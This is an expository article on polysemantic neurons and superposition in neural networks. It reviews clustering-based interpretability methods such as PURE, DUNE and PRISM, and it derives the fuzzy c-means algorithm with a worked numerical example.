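# Fuzzy c-means memberships as a description of polysemantic units in neural networks

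## Polysemantic units, superposition and clustering

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A unit is a component that produces a single number, called its activation, for each input. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each layer contains a block of 3,072 neurons, the most familiar kind of unit. Each word or word fragment therefore produces a list of 3,072 activations in each block. This list, called the activation vector, can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

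Many units respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe. Fuzzy c-means is a clustering algorithm that gives each item a degree of membership in every cluster instead of assigning it to just one. These graded memberships could suit a unit with several meanings, depending on what the unit is doing. Superposition, the leading account of what such units do, has a definite mathematical form, so one can check the memberships against it.

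### Units with several meanings

The usual example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until it excites the neuron strongly, produces whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common feature such as a curve or sheen shared by eyes and headlights. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic and explains why they make a network harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

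Language models also have polysemantic neurons, which are easy to miss. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of open models for neurons that detect compound words such as "prime factors" while ignoring the same words in other pairings. They found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly, but on a much wider body of text, the same neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One of them, in the smallest Pythia model, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would have taken it for a detector of a German word fragment.

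The strictest definitions require more than strong activation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a polysemantic neuron activate strongly for two distinct concepts and that changing its activation alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. The second condition is needed because a neuron can respond to a concept without the rest of the network using that response.

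A neuron with several triggers can still represent a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons faceted, because its triggers share a meaning, and contrast it with one that activates for dice and for poetry. They concede that the distinction is subjective, since nobody has a formal account of what it is for triggers to share a meaning. Neuron 4e:55 has three distinct triggers but plausibly only two meanings, since cat faces and cat legs can be seen as facets of one concept, while car fronts belong to another. Barez and colleagues use a definition that complicates the distinction further: a concept is a distinct and reusable piece of information that need not have any natural human description. Under this definition, a neuron could appear to respond to unrelated things simply because people have no word for the one concept it tracks.

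### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic units by a shortage of room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out in full and showed it happening in small networks. They start from the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that the directions add up:

x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of concept i, and the coefficient fᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. A description of this form is an additive code. For a French sentence about a dog, the coefficients for French and for dogs can both be large, since raising one does not lower the other. In superposition, there are more directions dᵢ than dimensions. The hypothesis relies on the coefficients being sparse, meaning that only a few are nonzero on any one input.

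A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that fit nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues point out from a known mathematical result. Using these directions to represent concepts causes interference, because when one concept is present, every direction that overlaps with its own also picks up a faint signal. Since the directions outnumber the neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one concept.

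Representing two concepts in one dimension can reduce a network's error when the concepts are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the two directions are +1 and −1, so that x = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can treat a positive x as the first concept and a negative x as the second. It is wrong only when both concepts are present, because they cancel and it detects neither. For p = 0.01 that happens on one input in 10,000, and the expected squared error is 0.0002. If the dimension represented only one of the concepts, the error would be 0.01, fifty times as much. The advantage disappears once p reaches one half. It also depends on a decoder that cuts off negative values, because the best purely linear decoder recovers only half of each concept's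 variance, however rare the concepts are.

Three concepts in a plane behave in much the same way. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and only the first concept is present, with coefficient t, projecting the input onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero then gives the correct coefficients. When two concepts are equally present, each reduces the other's value to half its true strength. When all three are equally present, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no concepts present.

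Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two difficulties. The network has to tell whether a concept is present or a different one is weakly activating the same units, which is fairly easy with a threshold. It also has to handle two overlapping concepts that are present together, which is much harder. If concepts are independent and each is present with probability p, the chance of this harder case scales with p². For phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", it never arises, because a given word can complete only one of them.

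Training finds these arrangements, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five concepts of differing importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since proved how large the gain from overlap can be in a closely related model. With a cubic activation function, many more concepts than dimensions and very sparse inputs, the maximum reduction in reconstruction error from a layer of n dimensions grows in proportion to n³, compared with n when concepts don't overlap.

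In full-sized models the evidence is more piecemeal. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that all activate for "social security" and mostly not for either word alone. Each neuron also activates for many other things, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed, because the three neurons' other triggers rarely coincide. We would expect this pattern under superposition, but this example doesn't establish how many concepts a whole layer represents relative to its number of dimensions.

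### Polysemanticity from other causes

Polysemanticity can be observed in a single unit, but superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and demonstrating it conclusively would require identifying more concepts than the layer has neurons. Superposition implies polysemantic units, but the converse does not hold. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

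The simplest alternative is a rotation. Suppose two concepts each lie along their own neuron, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. As Shi and colleagues note, each neuron now responds to both concepts, yet the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. This happens even though there are enough dimensions for both concepts. Such a rotation is expected in parts of a network where no operation singles out the individual coordinates. It is more surprising for neurons proper, because each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, and concepts that share a neuron can interfere with each other.

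Polysemantic units may also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as concepts. In these networks, the random starting weights can happen to place several concepts near the same neuron. Pressure towards sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep them there, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

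Some apparent polysemanticity in language models may come from spelling. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neuron activations for sentences that share a word but not a meaning (a river bank and a savings bank) with those for sentences that share a meaning but not a word. Across 407 ambiguous words and nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. A neuron that activates for both kinds of bank may therefore be detecting the word "bank" rather than compressing two concepts. It is less clear how much this inflates the usual counts of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for it in GPT-2, an average of roughly 10% of the neurons labeled polysemantic lost that label across layers, which they regard as a lower bound.

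Word fragments could have a similar effect. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) lists the splitting of words into reusable pieces among the causes of polysemanticity, and finds that in GPT-2 the most active neurons for the two classes of a film-review dataset overlap by more than 60%. This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because the paper counts the top 30% of neurons as the most active and because positive and negative film reviews are already related.

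The observer is another possible source of apparent polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the strongest examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. A description of polysemantic units that assumes superposition may therefore be right for only some of the units in a layer.

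### Additive codes and clusters

The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. It uses many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but only a few coefficients are non-zero on any one input. Each coefficient is the activation of one component of the autoencoder, called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will respond to a single concept.

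Latents are also units, and they do not always have a single meaning. In the autoencoders Ait Hou and Hwa examined, 18% to 36% of the latents active for ambiguous words failed to separate the senses, depending on the model and layer. Quadrupling the number of latents made almost no difference. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect another kind of mixed latent, because requiring an autoencoder to be both sparse and accurate pushes it to merge concepts that often occur together.

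Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without predefined labels. Each group has a prototype, a central point that represents its members. Gurnee and colleagues describe a basic test for polysemanticity that uses clustering. One collects the texts that strongly activate a neuron, clusters their activation vectors and looks at what the members of each cluster have in common. If several clusters have unrelated meanings, the neuron is probably polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses clusters of triggers to write explanations of polysemantic neurons.

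The most common clustering methods, including k-means, make a hard assignment, which puts every item in exactly one cluster. This is awkward when an item contains two concepts. Suppose the network that contains neuron 4e:55 is shown a photograph of a cat sitting on the bonnet of a car. A hard method has to assign the photograph to either the cat cluster or the car cluster, so the description omits half of what excited the neuron. Fuzzy c-means instead gives the photograph a membership between 0 and 1 in each cluster, and a membership of 0.5 in both looks like the better description.

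However, an item's memberships must sum to one. Suppose a second photograph is too blurred to show a cat or a car, and its activation vector lies equally far from both prototypes. If these are the only two clusters, it also gets memberships of 0.5 and 0.5. An additive code would distinguish the two photographs, giving two large coefficients for the cat on the car and two near zero for the blurred image. In fuzzy c-means, a membership of 0.5 in each of two clusters can therefore mean either that both concepts are present or only that the item is no closer to one prototype than to the other.

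## What gets clustered, and what hard clustering has found

The memberships of 0.5 for the cat on the car described a photograph, not neuron 4e:55. Whether a membership describes a polysemantic unit depends on which items are clustered. That choice comes before the choice between hard and graded assignment.

### Inputs, layers or units

Most published methods cluster the inputs that strongly activate one unit and describe the unit by the resulting set of clusters, perhaps with their sizes. A membership of 0.7 in a cat cluster therefore describes one photograph rather than the unit. If each input contains only one of the unit's concepts, even a highly polysemantic unit can produce no graded memberships. For example, if 60 of a neuron's 100 strongest inputs show cats and 40 show cars, hard assignment gives a profile of 60% cats and 40% cars. If a fuzzy method gives each photograph a membership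 of 0.95 in its own cluster and 0.05 in the other, the averages are 59% and 41%, which adds nothing to the description of the neuron. Graded memberships can add information only for inputs that fall between clusters.

One can instead cluster the activation vectors of a whole layer over a broad sample of inputs. The items are still inputs, but they are not chosen by how strongly one unit responds to them. An input's memberships then reflect how close its activation vector is to each prototype. Individual units appear only as coordinates of the prototypes, and a polysemantic unit has a large coordinate in several of them. Those coordinates describe the unit, but they are not memberships and need not sum to one.

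The units themselves can also be clustered. This requires a vector for each unit, such as its incoming weights or its activations over a fixed set of inputs. For a latent of a sparse autoencoder, the natural choice is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Membership is a property of the unit only when the units are what is being clustered. A membership of 0.5 in each of two clusters then means that the unit lies midway between two groups of units.

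No published study appears to have compared fuzzy c-means with hard clustering on any of these items for polysemantic units. The closest evidence comes from hard clustering methods, most of which cluster the inputs to one unit.

### Clustering inputs by what drives the unit

Clustering photographs or texts requires a vector for each one. Several methods use contributions, meaning how much each unit in the layer below adds to the unit's activation. The layer's activation vector is another option, but it reflects everything in the input, including things the unit ignores.

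Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of four lower units, which respond to whiskers, fur, windscreens and wheels, with weights 2, 1, 2 and 1. A photograph of a cat activates the lower units at 3, 2, 0 and 0. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives the contribution vector (6, 2, 0, 0), which sums to an activation of 8. A photograph of a car activates the lower units at 0, 0, 3 and 2, so its contribution vector is (0, 0, 6, 2), which also sums to 8. The neuron's activation is the same for both photographs, but their contribution vectors are at right angles.

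Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this idea to the next-to-last layer of three ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. For each neuron, they collected the 100 images from the ImageNet test set that activated it most. For each image, they multiplied the activation of every lower-layer neuron by the gradient, which measures how much the upper neuron's activation changes when the lower one changes slightly. For a plain weighted sum, this gives exactly the contributions in the example. They then ran k-means on the resulting vectors, one per image. K-means places a chosen number k of prototypes to keep the total squared distance from items to their nearest prototypes small. Each prototype defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image is assigned to the one with the nearest prototype.

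With k set to 2, neuron 1381 of ResNet-50 separates into printed letters and orcas, and neuron 915 into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To test the method more widely, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that drove the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. Good clusters have small distances within them and large distances between them. On this measure, PURE did better than clustering the layer's activation vectors for every k from 2 to 5. It did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another general-purpose image model. The activation vectors did worse partly because they also reflected irrelevant content. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, images were far apart because some contained airplanes or boats.

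Splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer, which suggests that most were fairly monosemantic by this measure. K-means with k set to 2 returns two clusters for any neuron, including neuron 1, whose top images all show chains. The number of meanings therefore has to be inferred from the distance between the clusters rather than from how many there are.

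The results also show the opposite failure. Neurons 1177 and 141 each seem to have three meanings, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that two clusters do not separate these meanings well. Graded memberships would not have fixed this, because with two prototypes the third meaning still has none of its own. Its images may receive intermediate memberships that look like a blend of the other two meanings.

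Other errors came from the distances. Images of lacewings had very similar contributions for neuron 614, as did images of buckeyes for neuron 1055, and these tight groups made the clustering differ from CLIP's grouping. For neuron 271, CLIP's grouping may itself be the source of the error. This neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, but they may be two facets of one concept for the neuron.

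### Neuron embeddings and the threshold for merging

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, used the same kind of product on GPT-2 small. Foote multiplied the vector that enters a block of neurons, entry by entry, by a neuron's incoming weights, and called the result a neuron embedding. Its entries are contributions, as in the cat and car example. From 10,000 web texts, Foote kept up to 100 per neuron that activated it to at least 75% of its highest known activation. Foote took the first 100 to pass this threshold rather than the strongest 100, because weaker activations can reveal behaviours that the strongest don't show.

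The distance between two embeddings is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Hierarchical clustering starts with each text in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair. Foote stopped the merging at a distance of 0.5. This threshold replaces k, so different neurons can have different numbers of clusters.

Multiplying the vectors by the neuron's weights made the clusters clearer. Across all neurons in the model, the median distance within clusters fell from 0.31 with the unweighted vectors to 0.21 with the weighted embeddings, and the median distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. PURE's comparison gave a similar result in image networks. Both results indicate that a unit should be described by the part of the input it uses.

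One neuron in layer 7 gave six clusters, two of which concern numbers of events. Foote's method also produces a tree of merges, in which those two clusters are close together. A hard cut at 0.5 separates them and a looser one would combine them, but the tree shows their relation in either case. When meanings are nested, the tree is an alternative to graded membership, though it still gives each text only one position in it.

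In another neuron, a common behaviour outnumbered a rare one by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a sample of 100 texts contains about two examples of the rare behaviour, and a reader could easily mistake the neuron for a monosemantic one. Clustering with a distance threshold can put two unusual texts in their own cluster. k-means with two prototypes may instead split the large group, if that reduces the total squared distance more.

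Inputs that contain two concepts are harder for any of these methods. In the invented example, a cat sitting on a car activates the lower units at 3, 2, 3 and 2, giving contributions of (6, 2, 6, 2) and an activation of 16. The cosine distance from this vector to both the cat photograph and the car photograph is about 0.29, well within 0.5, although the two photographs are at distance 1 from each other. Hierarchical clustering still has to merge the vector with one side or the other, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which.

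Choosing strongly activating inputs also affects which in-between cases arise. A blurred photograph that activates the four lower units at 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 has contributions in the same proportions as the cat on the car, but its activation is only 1.6. If the neuron's highest activation is 16, a threshold of 75% of that maximum removes the photograph. This makes one of the two readings of a 0.5 membership, that neither concept is really present, less likely. But the threshold also removes photographs of a cat alone or a car alone, which reach only half the maximum, so selecting by strength can make mixtures look more common than they are.

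### DUNE: hard clusters with weighted members

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, went further and used the clusters to rebuild the network, replacing each polysemantic unit with several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original. Most of the tests used DINOv2. In the main experiment, *DUNE* collected the 400,000 strongest activations of each unit in the final layer, with each activation coming from one patch of an ImageNet image, and computed a contribution vector for every activation. It then scaled the vectors to length one so that clustering would depend on which lower units were involved, not on how strongly they contributed.

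DUNE clusters these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points. HDBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves isolated or ambiguous points unclustered. It also gives each clustered point a membership probability between 0 and 1. DUNE places the point in its most likely cluster and uses the probability as a weight when averaging the cluster's vectors into a prototype.

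This is the closest any of these methods comes to fuzzy c-means, but the probability measures how firmly a point belongs to one cluster and does not divide the point among clusters. A point's values need not sum to one. A patch with probability 0.6 in the cat cluster adds 0.6 times its contribution vector to the cat prototype and nothing to the car prototype.

DUNE next divides each of the unit's incoming weights among the subunits, so that the parts add up to the original weight. For each lower unit, it compares the corresponding entries in the cluster prototypes. If one cluster, or a small set of clusters, clearly has the largest entries, the subunits for those clusters share the weight equally. Otherwise all the subunits share it.

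In the cat and car example, the cat subunit would have weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and the car subunit (0, 0, 2, 1). The photograph of the cat on the car gives activations of 8 and 8, and the blurred photograph gives 0.8 and 0.8. DUNE therefore distinguishes the two photographs, which no hard or fuzzy clustering of the scaled contribution vectors could do, because those vectors are identical. DUNE uses the clusters only to find the subunits, and its final output behaves like an additive code for a single unit.

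DUNE does require the fractions of each weight that go to the subunits to sum to one. This rule is appropriate because a weight, unlike the presence of a concept, is a fixed quantity being divided.

Bağcı and colleagues scored the subunits in two main ways. The coherence score measures how similar the 100 images that most activate a subunit are to each other, in the network's own representation. It was 36.2 for the original units of the base-sized DINOv2 model and 64.9 for DUNE's subunits, with an average of eight per unit. The simulation score measures how well a single concept predicts a subunit's activation across held-out images, including weak activations. It rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Splitting the weights at random gave scores of 35.7 and 13.4, so the improvement did not come simply from having more units.

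DUNE's advantage over additive methods depended on the measure. The best sparse autoencoder by coherence scored 56.9 and reduced the network's classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%, while DUNE left accuracy unchanged. But when three vision-language models judged which of two sets of top images was more coherent, DUNE won 67% of its comparisons, while semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, an additive code with no negative coefficients, won 78%. The factorization reproduced only 57% of the variance in the original activations.

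The subunits also have some effect on behaviour, which the stricter definition of polysemanticity requires. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove an object, such as a cake, from captions written by LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They zeroed all the subunits that supported the answer "Yes" to a question about the object. This removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects named in the original captions. Zeroing the original units in the same way removed the object from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. The subunits give much more control over a concept, but at this setting the intervention also damages the rest of the caption. Because it changes many subunits at once, it doesn't establish that each one stands for a single concept.

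The most direct evidence on the choice of clustering algorithm is the comparison with k-means. Bağcı and colleagues kept the contribution vectors and the division of weights, and replaced only HDBSCAN. The coherence score fell from 64.9 to 52.7, and the three judging models also preferred the HDBSCAN version. But k-means scored slightly higher on simulation, at 35.6 against 34.1. HDBSCAN seems to give cleaner top examples without predicting the full range of activations any better.

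The experiments do not show that graded membership caused the coherence gain, because HDBSCAN differs from this version of k-means in at least three ways: it lets the number of clusters vary between units, leaves some points out, and weights the remaining points by probability. The experiments did not include HDBSCAN with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of weighting. Leaving out ambiguous points may account for much of the difference, whereas fuzzy c-means gives every point a share in every cluster.

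### The number of meanings

A method that describes a unit by its clusters must also choose the number of clusters, k. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues object to fixing k in advance and set it automatically for each neuron, which lets them compare convolutional networks with transformers. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) use five clusters for every unit and check for duplicates afterwards.

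PRISM samples 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations. A separate language model turns the texts into vectors, k-means sorts them into five groups, and another model writes a description of each group from its 20 most strongly activating texts. If the five descriptions are similar, the unit is classified as monosemantic. On one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between descriptions was 0.38, and a human annotator who labeled the same clusters rated their coherence at 0.40, where 1 would mean a single consistent meaning. Because the text vectors come from outside the network, the clusters reflect general similarities between the texts, which may or may not be what activates the unit.

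Kopf and colleagues tested each description of a GPT-2 XL neuron by generating texts that matched it and checking whether the neuron activated more on those than on random texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. As they raised k from 1 to 10, the score of each neuron's best description rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but the average over all its descriptions fell from 0.75 to 0.61. They attribute the fall to coherent patterns breaking up into statistically indistinguishable subclusters.

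Part of the rise in the best score probably comes from having more descriptions to choose from. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions taken from other neurons, the average score was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five still reached 0.65. The fragmentation matters more for graded membership. If k-means has divided one pattern among three clusters, a text that fits the pattern is close to all three prototypes. Its fuzzy memberships would be spread across them and could be mistaken for a mixture of three concepts.

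NeuronScope clusters pieces of written explanations. Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o explain a neuron's strongest inputs, split the explanations into single-condition sentences, and convert those sentences into vectors for HDBSCAN. Their results for neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B show both kinds of counting error. The method ends with six explanations, all about programming. Two overlap heavily, because one concerns the symbol that opens a comment in Python and the other concerns the start of a line of comments. None of the six mentions calculation, although the initial explanations included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute".

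The resulting counts vary widely between studies, and several of them follow directly from settings that the researchers chose:

| Study | Items for each unit | What sets the number of clusters | Clusters per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | 100 images | Chosen in advance | 2, with 3 to 5 in further tests |
| Foote | Up to 100 texts | Distance threshold of 0.5 | 6 in the layer 7 example |
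| Bağcı and colleagues | 60,000 to 500,000 activations | Minimum cluster size and number of activations | Averages of 4 to 11 in vision models and 26 to 28 in language models |
| Kopf and colleagues | 1,000 texts | Chosen in advance | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pieces of explanations | Minimum cluster size of 2 | Layer averages of 2.2 to 5.5 |

These figures come from different networks, so they need not agree. But the number can also change a great deal within a single layer, depending on the settings. In the final layer of the base-sized DINOv2 model, DUNE produced an average of 4 subunits per unit from the 60,000 strongest activations and 8 from the strongest 400,000. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average from 8 to 11. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the number of latents in the sparse autoencoders they were comparing. HDBSCAN removes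 the need to choose k, but other settings still determine how finely each unit is divided.

Fuzzy c-means, like k-means, needs the number of clusters in advance. A wrong number would be harder to notice with fuzzy c-means because graded memberships can hide the error.

### Clustering whole layers

Concepts that can occur in any combination complicate the partitioning of a layer's activation vectors. Suppose that sentences are either French or English, and that each either mentions a dog or does not. Being French moves the activation vector 3 units along one direction, and mentioning a dog moves it 2 units along a perpendicular direction. The four kinds of sentence then lie at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2). With two clusters, k-means does best by dividing the sentences by language, because that removes the larger differences within clusters. The resulting prototypes are (0, 1) and (3,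 1).

This description omits whether a sentence mentions a dog, and graded memberships do not recover that information. A French sentence with a dog and one without are both at distance 1 from the French prototype, and they are also equally far from the English one, so memberships that depend only on these distances are identical for the two sentences. Four clusters would solve the problem here, but ten independent yes-or-no properties would require 1,024 clusters, one for each combination, while an additive code needs only ten coefficients.

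Bağcı and colleagues tested clusters of raw activation vectors as an alternative to DUNE. They treated each prototype as a direction and described each input by how far its activation vector extended along that direction, rather than by membership, so several values could be high at once. The k-means version reached a coherence score of 78.6 and the HDBSCAN version 80.1, compared with 64.9 for DUNE. But this score measures similarity in the same space in which the clustering took place, so high values are expected. On the simulation score, which does not have this advantage, the two versions reached only 27.3 and 25.7, compared with 34.1 for DUNE.

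These results suggest that prototypes of raw activations can pick out groups of similar images without explaining the activations well across their full range. We can't infer from them how fuzzy memberships in the same clusters would have performed.

### Clustering units and learned directions

Treating units as the items to be clustered seems the most direct way to give a polysemantic unit several memberships. But each prototype is then an average of units, and an average of polysemantic units need not correspond to any one concept. Suppose one neuron responds equally to cats and cars, a second to cars and dogs, and a third to dogs and cats. If the coordinates stand for cats, cars and dogs, in that order, the neurons' vectors are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no grouping stands out. More importantly, no weighted average of these vectors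 represents cats alone. This applies to fuzzy c-means as much as to k-means, since both build their prototypes from weighted averages of the items. A graded membership in such a cluster would relate the neuron to other mixtures rather than to the individual concepts it responds to.

Directions learned by a sparse autoencoder avoid some of this trouble, because ideally each one represents a single concept. Clusters of these directions would then group related concepts, such as different kinds of animal. But a graded membership would not necessarily indicate polysemanticity, because a direction halfway between an animal cluster and a food cluster might represent one concept related to both, such as livestock.

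Another way to give a unit several memberships is to cluster its parts. Kopf and colleagues pooled PRISM's descriptions of different neurons in GPT-2 XL and used k-means to sort them into 50 groups, with labels such as "Digital Tools and Resources" and "Legal and Administrative Affairs". Each description belongs to exactly one group, but each neuron has five descriptions and so can belong to as many as five groups. One could also cluster DUNE's subunits. DUNE splits each unit separately, so two units can have subunits for the same concept. Grouping those subunits across the layer would link one concept to several units, as superposition predicts.

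Counting how many of a unit's parts fall in each group gives the unit fractional memberships. A neuron with three descriptions in a group about law and two in a group about software would have memberships of 0.6 and 0.4. These memberships are only as reliable as the division into parts. If k-means has split a single legal pattern into three near-identical clusters, the pattern is counted three times, and the 0.6 reflects that split instead of the neuron's behaviour.

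## How fuzzy c-means computes memberships and what m controls

Fuzzy c-means computes memberships from distances. It takes a vector for each item, a number of clusters and a value for the fuzziness parameter m. It returns a prototype for each cluster and each item's membership in every cluster. J. C. Dunn published a special case in 1973, and James Bezdek described the general algorithm in a 1981 book. The procedure is the same whether the items are photographs, activation vectors or units.

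### The objective

With n items and c clusters (c plays the part of k in k-means), the algorithm looks for the memberships and prototypes that minimize

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵐ dᵢⱼ²

Here uᵢⱼ is the membership of item i in cluster j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance from item i to the prototype of cluster j. Every membership lies between 0 and 1, and each item's memberships sum to one. Cannon, Dave and Bezdek (1986), in *Efficient Implementation of the Fuzzy c-Means Clustering Algorithms*, also require that no cluster be empty or contain every item in full. Without the sum-to-one rule, setting every membership to zero would give J = 0. Possibilistic clustering drops the rule, so it needs another term in the objective to prevent this.

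If every membership is 0 or 1, raising it to the power m changes nothing, and J is the total squared distance that k-means minimizes. The exponent affects only partial memberships, reducing what they add to J. Suppose an item lies at a squared distance of 16 from each of two prototypes. Placing it wholly in one cluster adds 16 to J, while splitting it evenly with m = 2 adds 0.5² × 16 for each cluster, or 8 in total.

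Splitting an item's membership can also lower the objective when the item is clearly nearer to one prototype. If the squared distances are 1 and 4, hard assignment to the nearer cluster adds 1 to the objective. With m = 2, memberships of 0.8 and 0.2 add 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. The exponent causes this reduction, so a graded membership is not in itself evidence that two groups overlap.

With m = 1, an item's contribution to the objective is a weighted average of its squared distances to the cluster centers, which is minimized by giving all the weight to the nearest center. Klawonn (2004), in *Fuzzy Clustering*, suggests that this was probably the main reason for introducing the exponent, since allowing memberships between 0 and 1 does not by itself produce them.

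### Deriving the two updates

No formula gives the best memberships and prototypes together, but each set is easy to find when the other is fixed.

With the prototypes fixed, each item can be treated separately. For a single item, drop the subscript i and write uⱼ and dⱼ. The task is to minimize Σⱼ uⱼᵐ dⱼ² while keeping Σⱼ uⱼ = 1. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is an extra unknown that builds this constraint into the expression:

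L = Σⱼ uⱼᵐ dⱼ² − λ(Σⱼ uⱼ − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each uⱼ to zero gives

m uⱼ^(m−1) dⱼ² = λ

The left side is the rate at which the objective J rises as membership in cluster j grows. Since λ is the same for every cluster, these rates must all be equal at the minimum. If they differed, moving a little membership from the cluster with the higher rate to the one with the lower rate would reduce J. In the example with squared distances of 1 and 4, the rates are 2 × 0.8 × 1 and 2 × 0.2 × 4, both 1.6.

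Solving for uⱼ shows that it is proportional to dⱼ^(−2/(m−1)). Dividing by the sum over all clusters makes the memberships add to one, which also eliminates λ:

uᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ^(−2/(m−1)) / Σₗ dᵢₗ^(−2/(m−1))

The formula divides by zero when an item sits exactly on a prototype. The item then gets a membership of 1 in that cluster and 0 in the others. If several prototypes coincide with the item, their clusters can share the membership in any proportions.

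With the memberships fixed, setting the derivative of J with respect to the prototype vⱼ to zero gives Σᵢ uᵢⱼᵐ (vⱼ − xᵢ) = 0, where xᵢ is the vector of item i. Therefore

vⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼᵐ xᵢ / Σᵢ uᵢⱼᵐ

Each prototype is an average of all the items, weighted by their memberships raised to the power m, so ambiguous items count for less. With m = 2, an item split evenly between two clusters has a weight of 0.25 in each, or 0.5 in total, while an item wholly in one cluster has a weight of 1. Bezdek, Ehrlich and Full (1984) wrote that the exponent "essentially controls sensitivity to noise".

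The algorithm alternates between the two updates:

1. Choose c, m, a stopping tolerance and starting prototypes.
2. Compute every item's memberships from its distances to the prototypes.
3. Recompute the prototypes from the memberships.
4. Recompute the memberships. If none has changed by more than the tolerance, stop. Otherwise go back to step 3.

### One iteration by hand

Suppose five items lie on a line at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, and the two cluster prototypes start at 1 and 9. With m = 2, an item's membership in the first cluster simplifies to d₂² / (d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are its distances from the first and second prototypes.

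| Item | Squared distances to the prototypes | Memberships | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 81 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.976 and 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 and 64 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 5 | 16 and 16 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 9 | 64 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 10 | 81 and 1 | 0.012 and 0.988 | 0.0001 and 0.976 |

The weighted sum of positions for the first cluster is 0 × 0.976 + 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.0001, or about 2.251. Dividing this by the sum of the weights, about 2.226, moves the first prototype from 1 to about 1.01. By symmetry, the second moves from 9 to about 8.99. Recomputing the memberships changes each by at most about 0.0003, so a run with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop here.

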